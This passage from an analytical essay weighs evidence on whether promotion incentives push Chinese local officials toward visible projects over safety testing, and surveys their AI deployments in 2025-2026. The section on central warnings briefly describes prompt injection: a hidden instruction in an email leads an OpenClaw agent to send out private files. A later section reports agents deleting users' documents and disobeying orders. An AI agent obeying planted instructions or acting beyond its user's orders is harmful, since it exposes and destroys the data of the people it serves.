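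*Essays in Chinese political economy* (Wiebe, 2020), a doctoral thesis, reached a similar conclusion using newly collected data on city leaders, finding no link between growth and promotion. The result held across different definitions of promotion, measures of growth and statistical models. Wiebe also found no link among leaders with connections, those without, or those with good environmental records, and the anti-corruption drive that began in 2012 did not change the result.

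Wiebe reanalysed five papers by other researchers that had found a link for city leaders. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, a summary on a statistics blog, Wiebe attributed the positive results to data errors or to modelling choices that gave different results when reasonably changed. The evidence for county leaders held up better, though Wiebe agreed with a reader that it was only a correlation.

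Pang and colleagues objected that this was not strictly replication, because Wiebe had no access to the original data. Wiebe largely met the objection in a 2024 article that reanalysed three of the papers, by Yao and Zhang, Li and colleagues, and Chen and Kung, using their published data. Wiebe had to correct the column headings in Li and colleagues' promotion file, and obtained the raw records of leaders' careers from Kung to check Chen and Kung's paper.

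Wiebe found faults in that paper's variable for mayors' promotions. Manso (2026), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, reports that correcting them left the result unchanged, but also found other errors. Nearly a third of Chen and Kung's 1.2 million land sales were exact duplicates of other rows, and some of these recorded a single sale several times. A variable they described as the logarithm of land area was the area divided by a million.

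Chen and Kung found that firms tied to relatives of Politburo members bought land at a discount, and that provincial secretaries who granted the discounts were more likely to win promotion. The discount remained after Manso's corrections, falling only from 57.0% to 55.3% in one of the main comparisons. If the link to promotion is also sound, some officials were exchanging discounted public land for promotion.

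Readers of the blog also pointed out that a leader who is moved often will have run both fast-growing and slow-growing cities, so their average growth will be near the national mean however able they are. Wiebe replied that Yao and Zhang's method deals with this by separating leaders from cities, but he agreed that the effects might be too small to detect and wished the paper had included a calculation of this. The same doubt applies to Wiebe's own null result, because a weak test can miss a modest reward for growth.

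Zeng and Wong (2020), in *Time Is Power*, argue that researchers should measure how long local leaders wait for promotion, not just whether they are promoted. A single promotion, or the lack of one, rarely decides a leader's career. Using waiting time as their measure, they found support for the view that performance matters for promotion.

The two most recent studies of city leaders also find a reward for growth. Kefan Chen followed more than 1,600 city Party secretaries and measured the gap between actual growth and the city's target. Each extra percentage point raised the probability of promotion by 9–10%, and leaders who met their targets were promoted about a year and a half earlier on average. If the increase is proportional, as is usual in this kind of model, an official with a 10% chance of promotion would have about an 11% chance after an extra point of growth, which is a small gain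 for something hard to achieve.

Kefan Chen tests whether leaders gain by beating a growth target, which several can do at once, so this too is not quite a test of a tournament. Leaders' growth figures cluster just above the target, with 50% to 100% more cases there than Chen would expect without the incentive. Officials rewarded this way would take risks when about to miss the target and avoid them when comfortably ahead.

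Deng (2026), in *Demystifying Political Selection Using Large Language Models*, combined city leaders' biographies with economic data and news reports of public events. Economic growth significantly improved promotion chances, especially for Party secretaries, while protests had limited or inconsistent effects. This is a short conference paper and I would not rely heavily on it alone, but the finding about protests matters here because public anger is one way an official's superiors might learn of harm from a bad system.

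The evidence for a tournament is therefore strongest for counties, disputed for cities and weak for provinces. The county evidence is also getting old. Landry and colleagues' data stop in 2007, and by 2021 most of the provinces in Zhang's study were scoring counties on a wider range of criteria. All these studies test growth, revenue or population control, so they cannot show directly whether launching technology early helps officials get promoted.

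### Belief in a tournament

Officials can pursue good results because they expect a reward that their superiors do not give. City leaders see few promotions to learn from, and they keep reading in Party documents that achievements count. Some previously held county posts, where growth does seem to have helped people advance. Officials without a patron may have nothing but results to offer. Even those who think connections decide most cases could want good results as insurance, since weak performers rarely advanced in Jia and colleagues' data.

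Pang and colleagues tested whether competition for promotion affects how much effort city Party secretaries make. They measured effort by the share of the budget spent on infrastructure in 2000–2006 and by local government borrowing relative to output in 2006–2015. They expected secretaries to make more effort when there were more posts per eligible candidate, and when their growth ranking put them close to the cut-off, such as sixth to eighth when seven posts were open. Secretaries ranked well above the cut-off could relax, and those far below it might give up. Neither the number of posts per candidate nor closeness to the cut-off had a significant effect on spending or borrowing.

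Officials they interviewed said much the same. A typical answer was that performance can help "but it has never been the only approach", and some smiled as they said it. Pang and colleagues also found that officials usually predicted correctly who would be promoted. People this well informed ought to notice if growth had no effect on promotion, which makes it harder to argue that they are driven by a mistaken belief that it does. But they might predict the winners without knowing why they won if the best-connected officials also tend to run the fastest-growing cities.

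The null result from Pang and colleagues has limits too. They compared secretaries with one another, so they would miss any effort that the hope of promotion inspires equally in all of them. They would also miss a mayor who took a risk on something cheap, such as an untested AI system, which can cost far less than a new road.

To separate the hope of promotion from other motives, a study needs something that changes that hope and little else. Heavy investment alone does not show that officials are seeking promotion, because a 1994 tax reform that moved revenue to the centre also gave local governments reason to chase growth for the money, as Wiebe notes. Age is a better test, since secretaries aged 56 and 58 need the same revenue but only the younger has much prospect of promotion. Jiang uses secretaries' ages in this way in *Politically Induced Internal Trade Barriers in China* and finds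 that stronger competition reduces trade between cities in the same province. In *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that city leaders exaggerate growth more as their first term goes on.

If officials' behavior changes when they reach the age limit for promotion, even where growth does not affect who is promoted, a likely explanation is that they mistakenly believe it does. Surveys could check this by asking officials before each round of appointments what they think will count. Repeating the survey would also show whether their expectations change before promotions do, for instance among officials who, like analysts in the South China Morning Post, read the Party's 2026 campaign as a signal to play down headline growth.

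Researchers could make the same comparison for AI by recording how long city governments test their systems before launch under secretaries just below the age limit and under those just above it. If cities with younger secretaries tested less, neither tax revenue nor rivalry with other countries would easily explain the difference.

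## Visible achievements now, harm after the official has left

Superiors can reward only what they see. A visible achievement is a result that those who judge an official can see and credit to that official during the term of office. It differs from a real benefit, which leaves the public better off, and a project can produce either without the other. Five events from an imagined AI benefits system show how they combine:

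| | The public gains | The public loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Superiors see it during the term** | Launch event for a system that works | Launch event for a system with a hidden fault |
| **Superiors do not see it during the term** | Pre-launch testing; a prevented failure | A slow data leak |

The two launch events look the same on the day, and the official gets equal credit for both. Superiors notice pre-launch testing only as a delay. When testing prevents a failure, they notice nothing, because the claimants who would have lost their payments receive them as usual. In the data leak, the system exposes a few claimants' records each week, which could go on for years without consequences for the official.

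Harm that would normally emerge after an official has left can also come to light sooner. Amsterdam documented Smart Check's bias during a pilot, and a journalist can make a slow leak public overnight. Some faults are visible from the start, such as a crash at the launch event, so even an official who cares only about promotion has good reason to check that the system will run that day. That official has much less reason to spend six months looking for a bias that appears only in live use. Career incentives may therefore affect what officials test for as well as how long they test.

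### How long officials stay

An official's time horizon is the period over which they expect a decision's results to affect their career. Harm that appears under a successor usually falls outside that period. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Incentives and Outcomes*, found that in 283 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2009, Party secretaries moved on after an average of 3.4 years and mayors after 2.9.

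*China's Local Political Budget Cycles* (Guo, 2009) uses provincial yearbooks to follow county chief executives, the heads of county governments, from 1998 to 2002. Of those in their first year, 85% still held the same post a year later. The share was 75% for those in their second year, 65% in their third, 55% in their fourth and 42% in their fifth. Multiplying these rates gives a chief executive who launched a system in the first year about a 23% chance of holding the same post four years later, and a 10% chance after five years. The June-or-December example used a one-in-five chance that the official would still be in post when a fault came to light, which is about right for a Chinese county if the fault takes four years to appear.

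One in five county chief executives in their fourth year became Party secretary of the same county the next year. They would still be in the county when the harm appeared, but they would outrank the new chief executive, who might have to report the fault to the person who launched the system.

### Roads and sewers

Wu and colleagues compared city spending on transport (roads, bridges and public transport) with spending on environmental works (drainage, sewage treatment, waste disposal and parks). Cities that spent more on environmental works had cleaner air. A one standard deviation increase in this spending was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the share of days with top-grade air that year, compared with an average yearly improvement of 0.86 points. Drains and parks probably do little for air quality, so these cities may have been cleaning up in other ways too.

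City leaders continued to favor transport over environmental works, although the national leadership under Hu Jintao kept stressing environmental protection. Transport's share of urban infrastructure investment rose from 60.2% in 2000 to 72.7% in 2010, while the share for environmental works fell from 25.4% in 2000 to 19.1% in 2006 and recovered only slightly by 2009.

Wu and colleagues then estimated how a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor changed a leader's chance of promotion within the year:

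| Increase in | Party secretaries | Mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth relative to the predecessor's | +4.8 points | +10.0 points |
| Transport spending | No significant change | No significant change |
| Environmental spending | −8.5 points | −6.3 points |

Transport spending might still help a leader by raising growth, but this effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation in transport spending was associated with only 0.16 percentage points of extra growth the next year, and with land prices rising 4.5 percentage points faster. Cities earn much of their revenue from selling land leases, so the desire for revenue could again explain the road building just as well as career ambition.

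The negative figures for environmental spending are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues stress that they found only correlations, and suggest that leaders with little hope of promotion may be the ones who choose environmental works. If so, the works did not harm anyone's career, but the pattern would still fit the argument, since the leaders with least to gain from visible results would be doing the less visible work.

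I would put less weight on their conclusion that city leaders follow provincial calls for transport spending and ignore calls for environmental spending. They measured provincial leaders' priorities by counting web pages. They describe the links to city spending as marginally significant, but the t statistics are between 1.1 and 1.3, too low to be significant even at the 10% level.

The contrast between public works above and below ground is a closer parallel to launches and testing. In *Career Incentives, Land Allocation, and Local Government Debt in China's Mandarin Growth Model* (2026), Lu and Zhang describe a 2018 study by Wu and Zhou, who found that cities favoured roads, bridges and landscaping over underground infrastructure. Cities did this only under leaders still eligible for promotion, around the times when superiors assessed them. This matches Chen Jiaxi's account of neglected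 underground pipes.

### The third and fourth years

Guo argued that ambitious county leaders should also time their spending. Superiors rarely promote anyone in the first two years, so a burst of projects then is wasted and makes later results look less impressive. A burst after many years in post comes too late, because the leader is close to the age limit.

To test this, Guo measured yearly growth in government spending per person in about 1,700 counties from 1997 to 2002, allowing for revenue, subsidies and lasting differences between counties. Spending grew fastest around the third year in office for Party secretaries and between the third and fourth for chief executives. Guo's estimates imply that growth was about 2.5 percentage points higher at the peak than in the first year. The peak came shortly before promotion was most likely. About 6% of first-year chief executives became Party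 secretary of their county the next year, compared with 20% of those in their fourth or fifth year.

According to Guo, superiors have reason to reward this spending because they can take credit for the projects when their own superiors judge them, and because an expensive project shows that a local leader can raise money. Chinese critics call these "political achievement projects", and the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had published more than 400 articles about them since 2000. Chen and Kung (2014), in *Political Resource Curse under Authoritarianism*, followed 4,390 county leaders and found that those who spent more on showy "image" projects were more likely to win promotion.

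However, Guo measured total spending, so could not show that the extra money went to showy projects. New leaders also need time to plan, which could explain why spending speeds up at first. Planning does not explain why spending slows after the fourth year, but the leaders still in office by then may be the less able ones, whom their superiors did not promote.

*Capability and Opportunism* (Xi, Yao and Zhang, 2018) gives some support to this last point. It found spending cycles among city leaders too, but more able leaders, as measured by their personal contribution to growth, were less prone to them.

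Some work is visible to superiors but slow to produce results. Vortherms (2019), in *Disaggregating China's local political budget cycles*, studied education spending in 333 cities from 1994 to 2012. A 2006 reform gave welfare goals more importance in officials' assessments, so superiors began to look at education, although its benefits took years to arrive. City leaders responded by spending more on it at the beginning and end of their time in office, and least around the third year, when promotion was most likely.

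Officials might treat safety testing the same way if superiors began to score it. A project that started in a leader's first year would get thorough tests, while one due in the third year would get less attention.

### Officials with better and worse prospects

All leaders pass through a third year, so Guo's method cannot compare ambitious leaders with others. Wang, Zhang and Zhou (2020), in *Career Incentives of City Leaders and Urban Spatial Expansion in China*, made that comparison by estimating each leader's prospects from the age and rank at which they took office, since leaders who start young have more time to rise. Using residential land sales in 200 cities from 2000 to 2011, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in career incentives was associated with 9 kilometres of extra outward expansion, 23% above the average. They also found some evidence that very strong incentives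 pushed cities to spread too far.

The weakness of this measure is that a leader of 48 may expand the city because they have more energy than one of 57. Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang (2022), in *Cohorts, Competition and Construction*, avoided this problem by counting rivals. A city Party secretary competes mainly with others who took up the same kind of post in the same province and year. The size of this group depends largely on how many predecessors happened to leave, and it was unrelated to the new secretaries' ages.

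An average secretary had four such rivals. Having 2.4 more cut the chance of promotion by 6.5 percentage points, from an average of 48%. Where secretaries had 2.4 fewer rivals, and more to gain from effort, real growth was 0.3 percentage points a year higher, property investment was higher, and there were about 15% more farmland seizures. These places also had slightly fewer teachers, buses, doctors and hospital beds per person, but the overall difference was only 1.5% of a standard deviation and was not significant for any single service.

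The harms of this growth took longer to appear. Farmers who had lost land were about a fifth more likely than average to report injuries later in life. Areas with more seizures were more likely to contain "ghost cities", new districts that stand largely empty. These are correlations, and it may have been easier to take land from farmers who were already poorer or less healthy.

The result also seems at odds with the finding by Pang and colleagues that secretaries did not spend or borrow more when there were more posts per candidate. But they counted all eligible candidates, not just those who started together, and did not look at land. Seizing farmland costs a city little and brings in revenue, so a secretary could do more of it without borrowing more or spending a larger share of the budget on infrastructure.

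Lu and Zhang studied what happens when the pressure to compete is lifted. In some provinces, the central leadership appointed a new superior who shared a birthplace with a city leader already in post, and a shared hometown is a recognised basis for favouritism in Chinese politics. Among leaders without this tie, growth one standard deviation higher (about seven percentage points a year) raised the chance of promotion by 12.7 percentage points. Among those with the tie, growth no longer had a detectable effect. Wiebe, however, found no link between growth and promotion for city leaders.

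Leaders who gained a birthplace tie to a superior moved six to seven percentage points of their city's land supply from industry to housing. The price of residential land fell by about 19%. A year later, the city's debt was about 28% lower than it would otherwise have been, a reduction roughly equal to a year of new borrowing. Lu and Zhang reassigned superiors' birthplaces at random 500 times, and none of these false ties produced effects as large. Youthful energy is unlikely to explain the results, since the tie forms partway through a leader's time in office.

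Other parts of the result fit the argument less well. Infrastructure investment did not change, although ambition is supposed to drive leaders to build roads. Lu and Zhang also acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out provincial favouritism towards the tied city. The findings on housing conflict too. Property investment rose with career incentives in Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang's data, while Lu and Zhang found that leaders released more housing land when the incentive weakened. Prices may explain part of the difference, because scarce land is expensive and property investment counts the money spent. In all three studies, leaders use land differently when their prospects change, but the findings differ on what ambitious leaders do with it.

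### Do residents want visible projects?

Visible projects may be what people want. Wu and colleagues accept that Chinese residents might have preferred to get richer first and deal with pollution later. If so, the cities that built roads were serving them well.

Residents' preferences cannot explain all of the evidence, since what residents want does not depend on whether a leader reaches the third year, faces fewer rivals or gets a superior from the same hometown. But this shows only that careers affect what leaders do and when. A useful bridge is still useful if the mayor rushed to open it before a promotion round. An AI launch timed to suit a career does harm only if the timing cuts short tests that would have found a problem, and none of these studies measured testing.

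The farmers who lost their land are the clearest case of residents harmed for the sake of an official's results. They had little say and were a small group, with about 0.6% of rural residents losing land in an average year. A faulty benefits system is also likely to harm only a minority of people.

### The Great Leap famine

Researchers' most extreme example is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of the late 1950s to raise output rapidly. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the Party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that provinces under alternate members took about 3% more excess grain from farmers, and that this was associated with about 1.1 more deaths per 1,000 people.

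These figures are no longer reliable. The editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that undermine its core findings. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a different method, comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in grain procurement between these officials was three times the gap between the two groups as a whole. This supports the original idea, but it comes from one of the same authors, and the editors refer readers to it for a discussion of the errors.

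Officials may have exaggerated harvests more out of fear than ambition. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, studied about 1,400 counties after the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a purge that began in 1957 and branded nearly half a million people enemies of the regime. In counties with more victims, officials were more likely to exaggerate harvests, they took too much grain from farmers, and more people died. Nationally, officials overstated the 1958 grain harvest by 88%. Between 1957 and 1959 the state increased the amount of grain it took by 40%, while output fell by 13%. About 30 million people died in the famine.

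During the Great Leap Forward, reported harvests were visible achievements that won praise from Mao even when the grain did not exist. But the famine is a poor example of harm that arrives after an official has left, because people began to starve within about a year. Officials were safe because their superiors wanted good news, not because they had already left office. Avoiding a labour camp is also a much stronger motive than winning a promotion, so the famine is weak evidence of how far ordinary ambition would lead an official to go.

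### Voters and disasters

Elected politicians face a similar problem, because voters may not notice a disaster that careful preparation prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties with the results of American presidential elections there from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, mostly direct payments to people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. Doubling relief payments gained the president's party about half a percentage point of the vote, but on average voters did not reward the party for preparedness spending.

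Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. The delay in benefits therefore explains only part of the neglect of preparedness, because voters give the president no credit even for the nearly half that arrives soon enough to claim. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. People can see a relief cheque and keep all of it, whereas they share a flood barrier with everyone else and cannot see how bad the flood would have been without it.

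The pattern therefore also occurs outside one-party states. However, the evidence covers only presidential elections, and a department head who runs an AI project answers to voters less directly than a president does.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters care about both equally, whereas legislators typically think the public cares more about relief and put it first to improve their chances of re-election. This does not directly contradict Healy and Malhotra, since people can care about preparedness and still not know, when they vote, who paid for it. Legislators who believe that preparedness wins no votes will neglect it even if they are wrong.

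## AI deployment by Chinese local governments, 2025–2026

Research on Chinese officials' promotions covers economic growth, land and roads, so it gives only indirect evidence about AI. Local governments' actions since January 2025 are more directly relevant. They put the DeepSeek language model into their offices, built data centres, and offered companies money to use an AI agent called OpenClaw. They moved fast each time, while the central leadership both encouraged AI and warned against rushing into it.

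### DeepSeek in government offices

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models of the time, and anyone could download and run it for free. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding of 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March.

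Chinese local governments used AI for very different tasks. On 4 March, Beijing's city government launched a 24-hour assistant that helps businesses register and fill in forms, and presented it as an "AI civil servant". Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, used DeepSeek for a chatbot, for the phone line that takes residents' complaints, and for dispatching emergency services. A Guiyang official told a press conference that the dispatch system could help save lives by recommending first aid.

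Wrong first-aid advice could kill someone, whereas a wrong answer about a form wastes some of a business's time. No government in Zhiding's count can have tested R1 for more than about seven weeks, and they also had to install it and train staff in that time. That may be plenty for a tool that drafts documents, but it is very little for an emergency system, where the dangerous cases are rare. Guiyang, however, may have added DeepSeek to a dispatch system that its staff already knew well. Shenzhen's government told residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that a professional team would remain on duty around the clock.

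The count of governments that adopted DeepSeek doesn't show how extensively each one used it, because a city with one chatbot and a city with an AI dispatcher each count once. Enthusiasm for DeepSeek also did not always last. In Nikkei Asia's March 2026 article *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, an official in an eastern province said that her government had pushed DeepSeek hard a year earlier but now mostly used Doubao, a rival from ByteDance, because it suited their daily work better.

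### Data centres in towns and counties

In February 2022 the central government adopted a plan to move computing to western China, where land and electricity are cheap. Over the next two years, governments and companies announced more than 500 new data centres, according to Thome, and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Some of the companies had no background in technology, including a maker of the flavouring MSG and a textile manufacturer.

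Thome reports that many of the centres stood unused in March 2025, but does not say what share of capacity was idle. Some may have filled up since. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* estimates that AI agents can use five to thirty times as much computing per task as a chatbot.

Data centre construction continued into July 2026, when *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) described a national scramble in which towns and counties were beating some major cities to new centres. The authorities in Dongguan, a city in southern China, planned to spend 100 billion yuan (US$14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island in the small town of Shatian. Jiashan, a little-known county near Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre. Some experts worried about overbuilding.

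The Shatian park is due by 2030. City leaders in the 2000s usually moved on after about three years, so if tenures are still that short, the leaders who announced the park will probably have left before anyone can see whether customers want it. They would get credit for the plan, and a successor would inherit any empty halls. This fits the pattern of officials pursuing visible achievements, but an idle data centre wastes money without endangering anyone. The building boom is therefore evidence about whether superiors reward launches, but provides little evidence about whether officials skip safety tests.

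### Xi's question and the October guidelines

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained at a meeting on urban development that local governments always proposed the same few projects, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) reports that he then asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Because his question was about developing industries, a mayor could reconsider building a data centre and still see no reason to delay deploying a chatbot.

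On 10 October 2025, two central agencies issued guidance on government use of AI, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025). The agencies told departments to test algorithms, outputs and security before launch, fix any problems they found, and clearly warn users about the system's limits. AI was to support staff, and people or other models were to check its answers to the public. Counties and lower levels of government were, in principle, to use models provided by higher levels instead of building their own.

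The agencies also said departments should avoid "blind pursuit of technological leadership", building without prior review, and forcing staff to use systems that do not help them. Agencies rarely warn against things that nobody does, so the list is some evidence that local governments were doing these things, though it does not show how often.

The same document could encourage an ambitious official, since the agencies welcomed experiments with AI agents. They also described the guidelines as a "basic reference" and attached no penalty for ignoring them. A county leader who skipped the tests would go against official advice, but the guidelines do not tie testing to the leader's yearly grade or make it a veto target.

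### OpenClaw subsidies

Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free software that connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging apps so the model can do tasks such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight. Its logo is a lobster, and Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters". By mid-March 2026, China had 85,000 active copies and the United States had 48,900, according to SecurityScorecard figures cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

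Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, moved first, publishing draft measures on 7 March to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", in which a single founder works with AI agents. The measures, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, offered to pay up to 40% of what a company spent on buying or building OpenClaw agents, to a limit of 2 million yuan a year. A company could also win up to 1 million yuan for a model project in fields including health care and government services. A Reuters report in The Standard further lists financing of up to 10 million yuan (US$1.4 million), free computing, accommodation and cheap offices.

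Other districts followed within days. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts that published nearly identical drafts in one week. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) dates the Wuxi high-tech zone's draft to 9 March, and Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) reports a draft from Longhua, another Shenzhen district, dated the next day.

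| Place | Date (2026) | Most support on offer | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | 10 million yuan | OpenClaw and one-person companies |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | 5 million yuan | OpenClaw, especially in manufacturing |
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 10 March | 20 million yuan | AI agents in general |
| Hefei high-tech zone | Early March | 10 million yuan | Open-source AI such as OpenClaw |

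These are ceilings in draft policies, and none of the reports records a payment.

The districts were mostly offering money to companies, but Futian, also in Shenzhen, put an agent into its own offices. Over the weekend of 7–8 March it launched a local version of OpenClaw that reviews documents submitted for health permit changes and sorts public complaints. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the document review used to take up to a working day and now takes minutes, and that staff use the agent's opinion as a reference. The developers had published the system's core code only in mid-January. Futian had run an earlier, DeepSeek-based version since 2025, so its staff had some experience with AI assistants, though less with one that plans and carries out tasks by itself.

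### Warnings from the centre

OpenClaw is risky because it can read private data, send messages to the outside world, and act on content that strangers wrote. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email, and the agent might obey it and send out private files. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a researcher who called this combination of abilities a "lethal trifecta".

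Regulators and state media had been raising such concerns for about a month when Longgang published its draft. On 9 March, the day of Wuxi's draft, *People's Daily* posted a long interview about the dangers of agents. By 11 March, government agencies, state firms and the largest banks had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices banned it, including on personal phones that used the office network, and others required approval first. Heise's *AI bot hype in China* reports that the national cybersecurity response centre gave authorities, state firms and banks similar advice. Longgang still held an OpenClaw conference on 14 March, where engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed the software for visitors for free.

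Longgang did not plainly disobey the notices, which covered computers in state bodies, because it was courting private firms and individuals. PolicyCN's *China's OpenClaw boom* concludes that the central authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments while remaining cautious about security. Futian is harder to classify because it used an OpenClaw-based agent for government work, but on a government network with existing security controls.

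The districts paid some attention to risk. Wuxi's measures covered compliance, and Longgang offered a 30% subsidy on storage devices with OpenClaw installed and marketed the devices as a way to keep data off the cloud. Chinese companies also sold versions of OpenClaw that used domestic models. These steps make data less likely to leave the country, but they do much less to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder or obeying a hidden instruction.

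In early May, three central agencies issued national measures on AI agents. The measures encouraged safe deployment and described 19 kinds of use, which gave local governments more guidance and more reasons to deploy agents.

### The campaign on the "correct view" of performance

Longgang's draft appeared less than two weeks after the Party opened its campaign against vanity projects and other mistaken ideas of good performance. The campaign applied to officials from the county level up, and the Party was preparing to replace leaders at every level before its 2027 national congress, according to *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?*, a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star. Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said some officials had blindly pursued AI, electric vehicles and tourist attractions to show support for government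 priorities. Xie expected the campaign to affect promotions.

Officials struggled to tell how the appraisal of economic growth would change. In Frank Chen's *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion* (2026), the researcher Tang Dajie says that the leadership had not explained this. Many provincial leaders took the cautious course of repeating central slogans and increasing their focus on technology. If superiors stop rewarding growth without saying what they will reward instead, innovation is a sensible guess, and AI is its most obvious form.

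State media praised the campaign's impact when it ended in July, but praise from the organisers' own newspapers is weak evidence. Local governments showed little sign of changing their behaviour on AI. Districts published the OpenClaw drafts at the start of the campaign, and Dongguan announced its 100-billion-yuan park in the final month. Nobody knows how many projects officials quietly dropped because of the campaign, and cancelled data centres get less news coverage than new ones.

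### What became of OpenClaw

Enthusiasm for OpenClaw faded almost as fast as it had grown. By mid-March people were advertising paid help with removing the software, as Cao and Jiang describe in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* attributes much of the adoption to anxiety rather than practical need. By September the United States had more copies running than China. In *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, Capelouto (2026) attributes the decline mainly to difficult installation and the cost of the model's output.

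Worldwide, weekly downloads of OpenClaw also fell from more than 1.5 million in mid-March to their level before the craze as rival agents drew users away, according to Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026) ("The father of the lobster, trapped in the lobster"). Caijing's *腾讯回应龙虾停止运营* (2026) reports that Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, will close its OpenClaw-based product on 24 December 2026 and is moving customers to another of its agents.

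People therefore gave up on one product more than on agents in general. Longgang's policy seems to have moved the same way, as the district stayed interested in solo founders after the tool went out of fashion. In June it recruited 40 people for a free course on starting one-person companies. Luo (2026) reports in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训* that they would build agents on Coze, a different platform.

### Documented harm

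The reports on these three episodes do not document any serious public harm from an AI system deployed by a Chinese local government. Thome noted in late March 2025 that there had been no widespread reports of outages or failures in government services using DeepSeek. Most of those services were then only weeks old, so a slow problem, such as a chatbot regularly giving one group of residents wrong advice, would not have had time to surface. Local governments also have little reason to publicise their failures.

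Some private users of OpenClaw called themselves "lobster victims" after agents deleted their documents or disobeyed orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By April, some people who had charged to install the tool were charging to recover lost files, according to an opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026). Nothing connects these losses to a subsidy. Local governments that offer free installation expose more people to the risk, but most users would probably have found the software anyway.

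The documented cost of the data centres is money spent on idle buildings. The three episodes therefore provide good evidence of haste, some evidence of known risk, and no evidence of serious public harm. Officials may have judged correctly that most of these uses were safe enough.

### Ambition or something else

Career incentives are one of several plausible reasons for the speed of deployment. These reasons predict different behaviour and call for different remedies.

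| Reason for moving fast | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Career incentives | Officials copy whatever superiors currently praise, even where it suits the area badly, and lose interest when the fashion changes |
| Local revenue and jobs | Money goes to companies that will settle in the area, and office software attracts little interest |
| Obedience to the national "AI plus" plan, which urges every sector to adopt AI | Local measures follow the plan, and officials also heed warnings from the centre |
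| Sensible experiment | Trials are small and varied, and governments publish results and drop what fails |
| Cheap open models | Use jumps as soon as a model appears, in private firms as much as in government |

Cheap open models explain a good deal of the DeepSeek wave, and companies moved as quickly as governments did. The port of Ningbo reported using R1 to recognise cargo and vehicles three weeks after its release, and by mid-February the carmaker BYD was putting DeepSeek into some of its cars. The worldwide rise and fall of OpenClaw also had little to do with Chinese officials' promotions. But free models cannot explain a 100-billion-yuan computing park, or why a district would subsidise companies' use of OpenClaw, which is free to download. Part of the reason for the subsidy is that OpenClaw was expensive to run.

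Revenue and jobs explain the OpenClaw subsidies better than the other reasons. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) says the district aims to attract developers and solo entrepreneurs, and the cheap offices and accommodation serve that aim. Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* notes that Longgang is home to Huawei, so the district could reasonably hope that founders would come. High-tech zones are also meant to attract companies. Districts competing for the same developers would copy one another's terms whether or not their leaders wanted promotion. Revenue and jobs do not explain cities' use of DeepSeek, however, because a city gains no taxpayers by using AI to draft documents.

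Obedience explains why the drafts appeared, but not everything in them. Longgang cited both the "AI plus" plan and a Shenzhen plan for one-person companies. Officials who simply followed orders would also have responded to Xi's complaint about data centres, but a year later a town, a county and many others were still competing for them. Obedience is hard to separate from ambition, since carrying out the centre's plans is one way to impress the superiors who decide promotions. The clearest difference is that an ambitious official has reason to follow the instructions superiors notice and neglect those they do not check.

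The evidence on whether local governments were experimenting is mixed. Futian measured the time its agent saved, a city in the east replaced DeepSeek with something that suited its staff better, and Longgang changed platforms, all as a sensible experimenter would. But six districts offered nearly identical subsidy packages within a week, which is a poor experiment because one district could have taught the others roughly as much. Cheng thinks the districts were competing over how many agents ran in their area and how much computing they used. Neither number measures whether the agents were safe or useful.

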